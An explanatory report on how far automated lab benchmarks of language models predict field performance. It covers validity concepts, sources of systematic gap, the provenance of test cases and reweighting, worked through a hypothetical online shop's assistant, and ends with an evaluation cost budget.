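# How far laboratory tests of language models predict their performance in real applications

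## What a test score can and cannot say about real use

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Companies use these models to build products such as coding tools, search engines and assistants that answer customers on shopping sites. Before they release a product or move it to a newer model, they usually test it, and much of the testing is automatic. One program sends the model prepared inputs, another marks the replies, and the marks are combined into a score such as 80%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that teams that skip this testing find problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others.

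The score measures how the model did on the test inputs, under conditions the tester chose. Most readers want to know how the product will do with its own users and live data, and can easily mistake the score for a measure of that. Official guidance helps only a little so far. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that closed at the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations that does not cover how to interpret results.

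### One evaluation from start to finish

An automated evaluation starts from test cases, each made up of a prepared input or task and whatever the scorer needs to mark the response, such as the correct answer or a list of points a good reply must cover. The evaluator's software sends each input to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Providers charge for this by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a word.

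A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns. For a quiz question, the scaffold may be a one-line instruction to answer with a letter from A to D. For a shop's assistant, it includes the order database, the returns policy and a loop that lets the model look something up, read the result and continue. A scorer then marks the response. For an arithmetic answer, the scorer only has to compare it with the right number. A reply to an annoyed customer is harder to mark, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to grade the first. The lab score is the share of cases that pass.

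*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, and it automates even the writing of the test cases. The tester chooses categories of harm, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and a language model writes prompts for each combination. The software sends each prompt to the model under test, another language model judges whether the reply is safe, and the software stores the prompt, reply and verdict together. The method is attractive because nobody has to read anything between choosing the categories and getting the final count. However, this also means that the score can include prompts no user would write, or verdicts users would disagree with, without anyone noticing.

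Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' messages. In real use, 60% of the messages are about order status, 30% are about returns and 10% are about disputes, such as a charge the customer doesn't recognise. The shop's engineers write 600 test cases, 200 of each type, to have enough disputes to learn how well the assistant handles them.

| Type of request | Share of real traffic | Test cases | Pass rate | Passes |
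|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Returns | 30% | 200 | 85% | 170 |
| Disputes | 10% | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| All | 100% | 600 | 80% | 480 |

The assistant scored 80% in the lab, but the shop's owner cares more about its field performance, which nobody at the shop knows yet. Field performance is the share of conversations, with real customers and live order data, in which the assistant does what the shop needs.

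### Construct, external and ecological validity

Test designers use the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test measures the ability or property its makers say it measures. AI researchers often neglect it. A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a fixed way to score them, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. For example, they equate a high score on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning.

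Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe the steps behind a benchmark's claims. Its makers start with a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim. For the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A flaw at any step can undermine the claim. For example, the AIME, a mathematics exam, bars calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's score on those questions is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

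Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% of the papers made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough. The papers end in 2024, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the sample of 46 papers that two of them coded. Still, only a very large coding error could change the finding that most benchmarks did not use complete real-world tasks.

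External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the original conditions, with other people, tasks or situations. Ecological validity is narrower. A test has it to the extent that its content, task and context resemble real use closely enough for the result to carry over. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who studies childhood aggression by watching children at free play in a school yard. The shop's test could easily have one kind of validity without the other. If the assistant scores about 80% again on a second set of messages made up by other engineers, the result has some external validity, because it held when different people wrote the messages. The test's ecological validity remains unknown until somebody compares those messages, and the rest of the set-up, with what customers do.

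In 2001, the psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed judging ecological validity on at least three dimensions. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) lists these as the nature of the stimuli, of the task or response, and of the research context. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models as content, task and context.

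*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) gives a good example of mismatched content. Researchers hoped, among other things, that programs that answer questions about pictures might help blind people. But the questions in VQA, a dataset with more than 750,000 of them, came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a "smart robot". When another project collected questions from blind people, the questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required the program to read text in the picture. The photographs came from the blind users' own phones, and many were too poor in quality to answer any question from. Models built for the older kind of question struggled, especially with the text.

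The same paper gives an example of a benchmark whose task differs from real use. In the benchmark, a robot follows directions through a house, such as going upstairs, passing the piano, and turning right where the hallway ends. De Vries and colleagues expect that people will ask household robots to find and fetch things, and will leave the route to the robot. If so, a robot could be excellent at the benchmark and still lack most of the skills the job requires. Tests can also differ from real use in context, as when an evaluator sends prompts through the API while the public uses a chat window. Wang and colleagues got somewhat higher scores on average through the API than through the chat window with identical prompts.

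A test can be sound in one respect and poor in another. For example, a shop could use real customer messages, which makes much of the test's content realistic, but send them to a bare model with no access to orders.

### The error in two parts

It helps to turn all this into an amount. For any evaluation,

lab score − field performance = sampling error + systematic gap.

Sampling error is the part of the gap between lab score and field performance that comes from testing a limited number of cases. The 200 disputes in the shop's test may happen to be a little easier than the disputes its engineers would typically write, and with 2,000 such differences would mostly average out. The systematic gap is the difference that would remain with unlimited test cases of the same kind. The two add up to the total gap by definition. If L is the lab score, U the score on unlimited cases of the same kind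 and F the field performance, then L − F = (L − U) + (U − F), where L − U is the sampling error and U − F is the systematic gap. The two errors call for different remedies, since more cases of the same kind shrink only the sampling error.

Statistical work on benchmarks mostly concerns the term L − U. NIST, for instance, has published a method for estimating what it calls generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy beyond the fixed items on the test, and tried it on 22 models and three popular benchmarks. Such estimates are useful, but even a perfect one would only tell the shop's owner U, and the owner wants to know F.

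The systematic gap between lab scores and real performance has four sources: the inputs, the running environment, user behaviour and the scoring standard. Each can make the lab score too high or too low.

| Source | The lab score comes out too high if | The lab score comes out too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | test messages are clearer than customers' own | hard disputes fill more of the test than of the traffic |
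| Running environment | the test database never times out or holds stale orders | the live product has a useful tool that the test set-up lacks |
| User behaviour | real customers leave out details and give up halfway | real customers spot the assistant's mistakes and correct them |
| Scoring standard | the scorer passes a courteous reply that solves nothing | the scorer insists on one wording and fails good replies |

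Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behaviour B as a function of the model M, the scaffold S and the context C, or B = f(M, S, C). Context covers the users, the subject matter and the oversight around the system. They imagine two hospital tools built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before answering. No test of the model alone could distinguish the tools, yet a patient might fare quite differently under them. This is a thought experiment, but the logic is sound. Predicting B from M requires knowing S and C or assuming that they don't matter.

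The four sources of error can cancel, because some may raise the lab score while others lower it. In the shop's test, disputes make up a third of the cases but only a tenth of the traffic. The assistant handles disputes worst, so the choice of inputs lowers the lab score. If the scorer were too lenient by about the same amount, the lab score would match field performance until somebody fixed the scorer. A single match between lab and field is therefore weak evidence that each source of error is small.

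### Four uses of a score

How much a systematic gap matters depends on how the score is used. The shop might read its 80% as an absolute success rate, or it might use lab scores to rank two candidate models, to tell whether a change made the assistant better or worse, or to decide whether the assistant passes a threshold for release.

The absolute rate is the least reliable of these claims. If the manager treats the 80% test score as a forecast and hires enough people to take over one conversation in five, any difference between that score and the real rate will make the staffing plan wrong by the same number of percentage points.

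A ranking can survive a large gap, provided that the gap is about the same for every candidate. Leave sampling error aside and write g for the systematic gap. Each model's field performance is F = L − g, so for models 1 and 2

F₁ − F₂ = (L₁ − L₂) − (g₁ − g₂).

If the gaps are equal, the last bracket is zero, and the models differ in the field by as much as they do in the lab. Suppose model 1 scores 80% in the lab and model 2 scores 75%. If both gaps are 10 points, the field rates are 70% and 65%, and model 1 is still the better choice. If the gap is 10 points for model 1 and 3 points for model 2, the field rates are 70% and 72%, and the shop would have done better to buy model 2 despite its lower test score.

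The gap between test scores and performance in real use is not reliably the same from one model to another. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three leading models under four scaffolds and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them. One scaffold, which told the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's rating for such help to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. If an application used that scaffold, scores from a test without it would be off by different amounts for the two models.

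The formula also implies that unequal gaps disrupt a ranking most when scores are close together. Wang and colleagues ranked seven systems by API score and again by score in the chat window, then compared the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ran from roughly 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on one where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. The average over nine benchmarks was 0.52. Correlations based on only seven systems are noisy, so the exact values deserve little trust, but the contrast fits the formula. This is a problem for buyers, who tend to need a test most when the candidates are close.

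Lab tests are more reliable for judging whether a change improved a system than for predicting how well it will perform in real use, because much of the gap between lab and real performance is likely to be the same before and after the change. They can still get the direction wrong when the test's mix of requests differs from real traffic. For example, new instructions might raise a customer service assistant's pass rate on disputes from 60% to 69%, lower it on order status from 95% to 92%, and leave it unchanged on a third type of request. If the test weights the three types equally, the lab score rises from 80% to 82%. But if disputes make up a tenth of real traffic and order status six tenths, and the same pass rates hold there, the overall pass rate in real use falls by 0.9 points.

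When a release decision depends on a threshold, what matters is whether the true success rate is above or below it. If the shop will release the assistant at a true success rate of 75% or more, a lab score of 80% justifies release only if the lab overestimates the true rate by no more than 5 points. A score of 95% would justify it even if the overestimate were 20 points. A team with some experience can do better by setting the threshold in terms of lab scores. If past releases that scored above 78% in the lab all gave acceptable service, a threshold of 78% already accounts for a constant gap between lab and real performance. The threshold remains valid as long as that gap doesn't change.

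Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a stricter rule, at least for claims about alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its users and makers intend. They argue that the evidence should come from the level the claim is about, whether that is the model, a single response, an interaction or the deployment. This seems right for an absolute rate. For a ranking or a direction of change, the rule is stricter than necessary if someone has checked that the gap between test and real use is stable across the things compared, but it is the safer choice if no one has.

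### Where the worry comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Egon Brunswik brought the term "ecological validity" into psychology in the 1940s. He used it to mean the correlation between a cue at the sense organs, such as an image on the retina, and the object it indicates, though few people now remember that meaning. He used a separate term, "representative design", for the principle that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, so that an experiment represents a definite set of real conditions. Later writers conflated the two. In the 1970s Ulric Neisser complained that memory research used materials and settings remote from ordinary life, and Urie Bronfenbrenner pointed out that an unfamiliar laboratory makes small children anxious and less socially competent, which matters a great deal in a study of how they behave at home.

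By 2020 the term "ecological validity" had become so loose that Holleman and colleagues wanted psychologists to stop calling for more of it and instead specify the context they were interested in. They complained that critics were using the term as a "blunt weapon" against experiments without defining it or giving any criteria. The same complaint applies to benchmarks. Any test can be called unrealistic, so the criticism is useful only when the critic specifies which real use they have in mind. This is easier for the owner of a product than for a psychologist, because the product has particular users, particular tools and a particular job.

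Software engineering research papers commonly include a section on "threats to validity", and many follow a classification by Claes Wohlin and co-authors. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) uses the four typical headings: internal validity (did the supposed cause produce the effect?), external validity (does the result apply in industry?), construct validity (do the measures capture the concepts?) and conclusion validity (are the statistics sound?). Robillard (2015), a software researcher, suspected that the practice had simply spread from the habit of a few empirical researchers in the 1990s, and warned that requiring such a section blindly would produce boilerplate.

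Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, read 91 papers that had won awards at the field's main conference over ten years. Twenty discussed threats to validity specific to the study in depth, 51 discussed them shallowly and 20 left them out. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering Research*, call the usual discussion of threats a "laundry list", written after the study is over, when nothing can change. They also object that such lists hide a trade-off between control and realism. A tightly controlled experiment gives a clear answer about an artificial situation, and making it more realistic means giving up some control, so researchers should choose the balance deliberately at the start of the study.

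Even researchers who openly report threats to validity usually don't estimate how much those threats could change their results. Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that language models answer differently from one run to the next. They ran each input 20 times when they compared LLM judges, but did not repeat the runs for their other questions, partly to save money and time. Readers can't tell how many points those results might shift on a second run.

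De Vries and colleagues applied the psychologists' concept of ecological validity to language interfaces in 2020, when such interfaces still played a limited part in daily life. In their ideal procedure, researchers record people who need help with a task as they use a simulated system, in which a hidden human does the machine's part. The researchers then train a model on the recordings and have the same kind of people judge it. Most benchmarks departed from this procedure in at least one of five ways: they used synthetic language, set artificial tasks, recruited people who would never use the product, gave participants scripts whose wording they copied, or allowed only a single question. Most researchers could not afford enough realistic data for training, so de Vries and colleagues suggested starting with small realistic datasets for evaluation alone. Companies with an assistant already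 in service could get such data from their user logs, but they rarely shared those logs because of customer privacy and the data's commercial value.

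## Where test cases come from and how they differ from real requests

The shop's engineers wrote their 600 test cases themselves. They could also have taken cases from public material, generated them with a language model, or sampled messages from the assistant's logs once it was in use. Whatever the source, someone keeps the cases that have clear wording and an answer a scorer can check, and drops the rest. Many real requests have neither.

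| Source | What testers tend to keep | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or paid writers | clear wording, one checkable answer, a chosen level of difficulty | careless or vague requests, the real mix of topics |
| Public material | finished work with a known outcome, free to publish | unfinished and private work, cases the model has never seen |
| Generation by a model | cases that fit a specification and pass automatic checks | needs that nobody specified, very short messages, some of the difficulty |
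| Usage logs | requests that an expert can answer and the company may use | ambiguous, private and out-of-scope requests, people who don't use the product |

### What each source leaves out

People who write test cases by hand usually follow rules. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) describes the rules for DROP, a reading test in which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Each question had to require reasoning about quantities, and an older question-answering program had to get it wrong. Rules like these produce hard questions with definite answers, but the proportion of hard questions in the test does not reflect how often people need such questions answered.

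Test cases drawn from public material tend to come from finished work. Many tests of coding agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) use software bugs that programmers have already reported and fixed in public, because the fix supplies the answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *AlphaEval* that such tasks have clear requirements and a fixed measure of success, while companies' own requests are loosely worded and leave important constraints unstated.

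Sometimes the rule for selecting test cases excludes difficult ones. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, describes a test built from 22,346 books in three university library catalogues, which includes a book only if two cataloguing agencies agreed about it. Across 465,187 works, the agencies shared a heading at the concept level 93.3% of the time but assigned identical sets of headings only 39.4% of the time. Requiring agreement makes the answer key cleaner, but it probably also removes many of the books that are hard to classify. A model may also have seen public test cases in training. Bommarito notes that accuracy fell by as much as eight points when researchers built a new test to match an old one.

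Usage logs contain what people really typed, but testers rarely use them unedited. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) based one of its tests on questions that people had asked an internal company assistant about a software product. An expert kept only the relevant and sensible questions and corrected the answers, which left 94 question-answer pairs. The test therefore excludes the irrelevant or nonsensical questions that users will continue to send.

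It can be hard to avoid leaving out questions that have no fixed answer. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) collected 322 questions by surveying 89 students at a university faculty in Warsaw, because the faculty's assistant had not launched yet and there were no logs to draw on. No single fixed page answered 157 of the questions, which needed live or personal information or were too ambiguous. Kucia and Gawlik could test the assistant's search only on the other 165. Fewer than half of the questions about class schedules, the most common category, qualified. They also removed duplicates, which makes sense for a list of distinct test items but hides how often people ask the same thing.

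Logs leave out some people who make their requests another way. If a shop's customers have learned to phone about disputes, its chat logs will contain few disputes, even if disputes are common.

### How a model generates test cases

Generating test cases is quick and can supply types of request that a team has no examples of. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) used generated requests to test assistants that recommend places to drivers, including an industrial one from BMW.

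The test requests are built from 13 features. Some describe the content of a request, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Others describe its style, such as politeness or slang. The rest add disturbances: missing words, fillers like "hm", and words swapped for others that sound the same, to imitate faulty speech recognition. The features allow 11,664,000 combinations, far too many to run. Rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a choice of food at a car repair shop.

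The software then gives a language model one combination, ten example requests, and instructions to play a driver, sound human and use at most 12 words. When the combination specified a polite request, an Italian bar, a rating of 4 and no disturbances, the model wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The sentence includes every feature, but few drivers would phrase it that way.

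Next, the software removes near-duplicates. It turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops requests whose similarity to another exceeds 0.8. The assistant answers the remaining requests. An LLM judge rates the wording of each answer, and a program checks the suggested venues against the request. A score below 0.75 on either check counts as a failure.

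Finally, the software takes the requests that failed or came closest to failing, mixes and alters their features, and generates new ones. It repeats this for three hours. Across all the systems they tested, Sorokin and colleagues found on average 2.5 times as many failures as with earlier methods. The method is therefore valuable for finding faults to fix, but its failure rate cannot be used as a forecast, because the search steers towards failures. In the driving tests, the best model failed on 24% of the generated requests, which does not mean that a quarter of drivers would get a bad answer.

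Sorokin and colleagues admit that the generator may occasionally write requests that don't fully reflect the intended features. If a request meant to contain slang comes out in neutral English, the results for slang partly measure how the system handles neutral English. Before the main runs, two experts from outside the project reviewed 50 generated requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. The share could be lower among the failures, because a garbled request is more likely to get a bad answer and a search that keeps whatever fails may collect such requests. The tests also used typed text, although drivers speak to the real system.

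A factual test question needs a correct answer as well as valid wording. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had a model read a passage, pick a topic, and write a question with an answer and an explanation. They checked 120 of these by hand and found that nine (7.5%) were not completely accurate. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, avoid most of this problem by starting with the answer. Their software builds a working program, records its result as the correct answer, and then has language models describe the program as a request. The description can still be wrong, so they verified all 120 cases by hand. This method works only for tasks that a program can carry out, and its requests are written from a known solution, which real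 users don't start with.

The last step is to reject bad cases, which may be a large share of the total. When Gill and colleagues asked a model for questions in the style of DROP, only 25% of the questions from an early prompt were valid. They then generated eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each of which required another call to a model. With better prompts and more filters, validity reached 100% on a sample of 16, then fell to 88.7% on a sample of 100, so the smaller sample had failed to reveal that the generator still produced invalid questions.

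Rejecting test cases can also distort the set that remains. Bommarito had 25 models write 62,899 documents to test how well software sorts texts by attributes such as subject and genre. A check for documents that gave away their own label at first flagged 15 to 20% of all documents, mostly by mistake, because ordinary phrases triggered it. One model returned no document for 14.6% of calls, mostly when the requested text was short. Bommarito noticed this and raised the model's output limit. Silently discarding the empty replies would have left too few short texts, which many real users send.

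### Difficulty, variety and rankings

Several groups have compared test cases written by models with ones written by people. The most careful comparison, by Gill and colleagues, covered DROP and CondaQA, a test of how well models understand negation. They kept a generated case only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. The generated cases were still mostly easier. On DROP, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on the generated ones, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 59.3 and 81.8.

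Expert review would not have caught this. Gill and colleagues showed 16 language researchers pairs of human-written and generated items without saying which was which, and the researchers generally preferred the generated ones because those items followed the guidelines more closely. The human writers had bent the rules a little and added some flair, which may be partly why their items were hard.

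The ranking of models changed too. CondaQA groups each question with four versions of a passage, and a model gets credit for the group only if it answers correctly for all four.

| Model | Groups fully correct, human-written | Groups fully correct, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |
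| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

Llama ranked first on the human test but last on the generated test. The percentages fit a test of only about 44 groups, so each group is worth more than two points and the exact order is uncertain.

Majurski and Matuszek got a more encouraging result. They generated questions from the passages behind 12 existing question sets and compared how models ranked on these with how they ranked on the human questions. The rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.61 for open-ended ones. However, they had first used a model to rewrite most of the human questions so that each made sense without the passage. "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the date of Super Bowl 50 at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. The comparison required this rewriting, but it removed the vagueness that separates human questions from generated ones.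 The 0.91 therefore shows that generated questions can stand in for human questions rewritten in this way, but it is weaker evidence for questions left as people wrote them.

Researchers have found that some models write very long test questions, which tend to be easier, perhaps because the extra detail hints at the answer. On the questions one model wrote, nearly every model tested scored close to 100%.

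Van Elburg and colleagues compared generated and human-written questions as tests of assistants that search documents and answer from them. All the systems did better on the generated questions. The two tests ranked the systems similarly when they differed only in how much text they retrieved, but when they used different language models, the rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the generated questions suited the writing styles of some models, including GPT-4o, which wrote the questions. The evidence is thin because each comparison had only four or five systems, but it agrees with Majurski and Matuszek's weaker result for open-ended questions, where style can also matter more.

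Bommarito's larger study compared 24 text-embedding models. A simple classifier trained and tested on the model-written documents scored 0.88 out of 1 at identifying their subject, against 0.51 and 0.56 when trained and tested on two collections of human-written text. Yet the embedding models ranked fairly similarly on model-written and human-written text, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.77. The model-written documents named their own subject about three times as often as the human-written ones. This partly explains the classifier's higher score but can't be the main reason, because deleting those words lowered the score by only about 3.4 points.

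Variety is harder to judge. According to *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), earlier research found that model-written search queries varied more in sentence structure than people's, but the two kinds of query led to different evaluation results. Generated cases can also vary in ways that don't matter to users. Kucia and Gawlik's generated questions covered more sources as their number grew, reaching 165 sources with 1,851 questions, but the first 165 questions covered 93% of the topics in the whole set. The students' questions concentrated on 53 sources, and a quarter of the students' questions that had a source concerned the academic calendar.

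The students' questions were also much shorter, averaging 6.8 words against 15.7 for the generated ones. A typical student question was "Timetable?". The faculty's search put the right page among its top five results for 82 to 90% of generated questions, depending on the set-up, but for only 53 to 55% of students' questions. The set-up that did best on generated questions had no advantage on real ones and took eight times as long as the fastest. Even 55% overstates how useful the search was, because a program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would have done equally well.

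Generated queries can mislead in the other direction as well. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared 1,000 logged searches of the Danish national encyclopedia with three generated sets to find out how often an ordinary search needs help from a language model, which is slow. They report that the generated queries implied a need in over 90% of cases, against 27.8% for real users, but the two figures don't seem to use the same rule. A safer comparison is how much the model's help raised the share of queries for which the search found anything, which was 14.2 percentage points for real users and 32.9 for generated queries in keyword style. Real users typed the name of a topic, which ordinary keyword search handles well. The generated queries used a richer vocabulary that matched the articles less directly, even after another model had shortened them into keywords.

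Better prompting can make model-written test cases somewhat more like real requests. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes plain model-written searches for scientific papers as too specific and too formal, but its own generation method produced queries about as realistic as people's, and 78% of direct comparisons ended in a tie. *PQR* (2026) found that repeatedly refining queries for shopping assistants brought their variety closer to that of real shoppers' queries but made them less realistic. Gill and colleagues found that a case can look right to an expert and still be too easy.

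### What audits of existing benchmarks found missing

A team that takes a ready-made benchmark inherits its makers' choices. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks for eight properties that matter when people work with a model. None of the 16 scored whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by showing uncertainty or citing evidence. Only one addressed whether users can steer how the model does the work, and only partly.

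The audit also shows that real data isn't enough. The coders gave Chatbot Arena, where people talk to models and vote on the replies, at least partial credit on four of the eight properties. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, got credit on one. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations and includes earlier turns, but it scores only a single reply. If the shop built its test that way, it would have real messages but still not know whether customers' problems get solved by the end of the conversation.

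The list of properties comes mostly from research on how people and computers interact, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another list would reveal other gaps. The coders' close agreement shows only that they applied the list in the same way. A shop probably cares whether customers can check what its assistant tells them about a refund, but it may not care whether they can steer the assistant's reasoning.

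Bean and colleagues found few complete real-world tasks in their review. They warn that weak links between tasks and claims can misdirect research and policy, and they offer benchmark makers a checklist. Tests also leave out whole occupations. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks that found a heavy bias towards programming. Bommarito searched all 1,451 task definitions in the best-known collection of tests for embedding models and found none on library cataloguing.

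### How AlphaEval turned companies' requirements into tasks

Lu and colleagues tried to fix this by starting from work that companies were already giving to AI agents. Their final set has 94 tasks from seven companies in six fields, including recruitment and clinical trials.

They first looked for partner companies that had real tasks validated by experts, people able to help write the scoring criteria, and a willingness to share anonymised data. They then met with each company at least weekly for about a month to learn what the work involved. One partner described its need as converting Word documents into a structured data format, but the agent actually had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields and check the constraints. This sequence was too long for one test, so the two sides negotiated which part to isolate.

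The test designers also had to find correct answers, which often weren't written down. In one recruitment task, the agent reads 24 CVs and selects six candidates, and the scorer compares its selection with the people the company had decided to interview. The company's decision is more authentic than an answer invented for a test, but using it as the answer assumes that the recruiters chose correctly.

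In the third stage, the companies put each task into a standard package with the request in its original wording, the input files and a scoring program. The researchers kept some of the ambiguity because it was what made the tasks hard. In the fourth stage, they ran strong agents on the tasks and revised them with the partners, usually three or four times. Several partners raised their standards as the agents improved.

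Collecting tasks from companies, as AlphaEval does, is probably the best of the methods described here for getting realistic content, but it is slow. The tasks are still a selective set, because they come only from companies willing to share them, and each had to be separable from the software and colleagues around it. The companies were also wary of revealing scoring criteria that competitors could use. The 94 tasks are not a sample of anyone's actual workload. AlphaEval's overall score gives each of the six fields equal weight, so a company that mostly does procurement would need to reweight the results to match its own work.

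### Reweighting the shop's test

The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its 80% counts order status, returns and disputes equally. To estimate the pass rate for the real mix of messages, its engineers can multiply each type's pass rate by its share of traffic:

0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 57 + 25.5 + 6 = 88.5%.

The adjustment changes the estimate by 8.5 points and needs no new test cases. The shop can keep all 200 disputes in its test, as long as the number of disputes doesn't determine their weight in the score.

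Reweighting requires knowing what share of real messages each type makes up. If disputes make up 20% of messages and order status 50%, the result is 85%, not 88.5%. A shop can find these shares by counting the messages in its logs before removing duplicates. If it hasn't launched yet, it has to guess and should try several mixes.

Reweighting also requires the test to cover every type of request. Suppose 5% of customers ask about something the engineers never thought of, such as a recall of a faulty product, and the other 95% are divided as before. The assistant might fail all of these new requests or pass all of them, so the overall pass rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 89%. Reweighting can't narrow that range, because the test provides no pass rate for the missing type. In the Warsaw study, 7.5% of students' questions were about the academic calendar, and the generator had written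 no questions on that topic.

The most serious limit is that reweighting assumes that the cases within each type are like the real ones. For each type, let p be the pass rate in the test and f the pass rate in real use, and let v be its share of the test and w its share of traffic. Leaving sampling error aside, and summing over all types,

lab score − field performance = Σ (v − w)p + Σ w(p − f).

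Reweighting sets v equal to w, which removes the first sum but leaves the second unchanged. Suppose real customers forget their order numbers and mix two problems in one message, so that the true pass rates are 88% for order status, 78% for returns and 45% for disputes. Field performance is then 80.7%. The first sum is −8.5 points and the second is +7.8, so the two nearly cancel by chance and the unweighted estimate of 80% is only 0.7 points too low. The reweighted estimate is 7.8 points too high.

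Kucia and Gawlik's data suggest that this second sum can be large. Within the same categories, the search still did significantly worse on students' questions than on generated ones, and it did worse in six of the seven largest shared categories. The exception was class schedules, where students' plain keywords matched the main timetable page and the generator's elaborate questions made the search less accurate.

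Dividing messages into narrower types can help. If the engineers find in the shop's logs that a third of order-status messages lack an order number, they can treat those as a separate type with its own weight. But they would first need test cases without order numbers, and they would have to read real messages to know that such cases were missing.

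## What it costs to build and run many test cases

A language model can draft hundreds of test cases for a few dollars, which makes automated testing look cheap. Most of the money goes on paying people to check the drafts and on running the cases that survive. The total is roughly

cost = drafting + checking + cases × repeats × configurations × (tokens × price) + judging.

Repeats are the number of times the evaluator runs each case. A case may need more than one run because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Configurations are the versions of the system under comparison, such as two models with two sets of instructions each. The bracket is the cost of one run. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens cost several times more each. The evaluator usually pays for judging on every run too.

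### A budget for the shop

Suppose the shop wants 600 new cases and has a model draft them, at assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each draft takes about 3,000 input tokens of instructions and examples and about 1,000 output tokens, for a total of about $0.024. The shop generates 900 drafts for about $22.

An employee who costs $40 an hour then spends five minutes checking each of the 900 drafts, which takes 75 hours and costs $3,000. The employee rejects 300 drafts and keeps 600, so each usable case costs about $5, including less than four cents for drafting. Rejecting one draft in three may be optimistic. If only a quarter of the drafts were valid, as with the early prompt that Gill and colleagues tried, the shop would need 2,400 drafts to get 600 usable cases, and checking all the drafts would cost $8,000.

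Each run is a conversation of eight turns, where a turn is one customer message and one reply. A simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play the customer, writes the customer messages, and an LLM judge marks the finished conversation. Running each of the 600 cases five times in each of four configurations produces 12,000 conversations.

| Item | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost of each | Number | Total |
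|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 3,000 | 1,000 | $0.0240 | 900 | $21.60 |
| Checking by a person | – | – | $3.33 | 900 | $3,000.00 |
| Assistant | 46,000 | 1,600 | $0.1620 | 12,000 | $1,944.00 |
| Simulated user | 20,400 | 480 | $0.0684 | 12,000 | $820.80 |
| Judge | 6,000 | 300 | $0.0225 | 12,000 | $270.00 |
| All | | | | | $6,056.40 |

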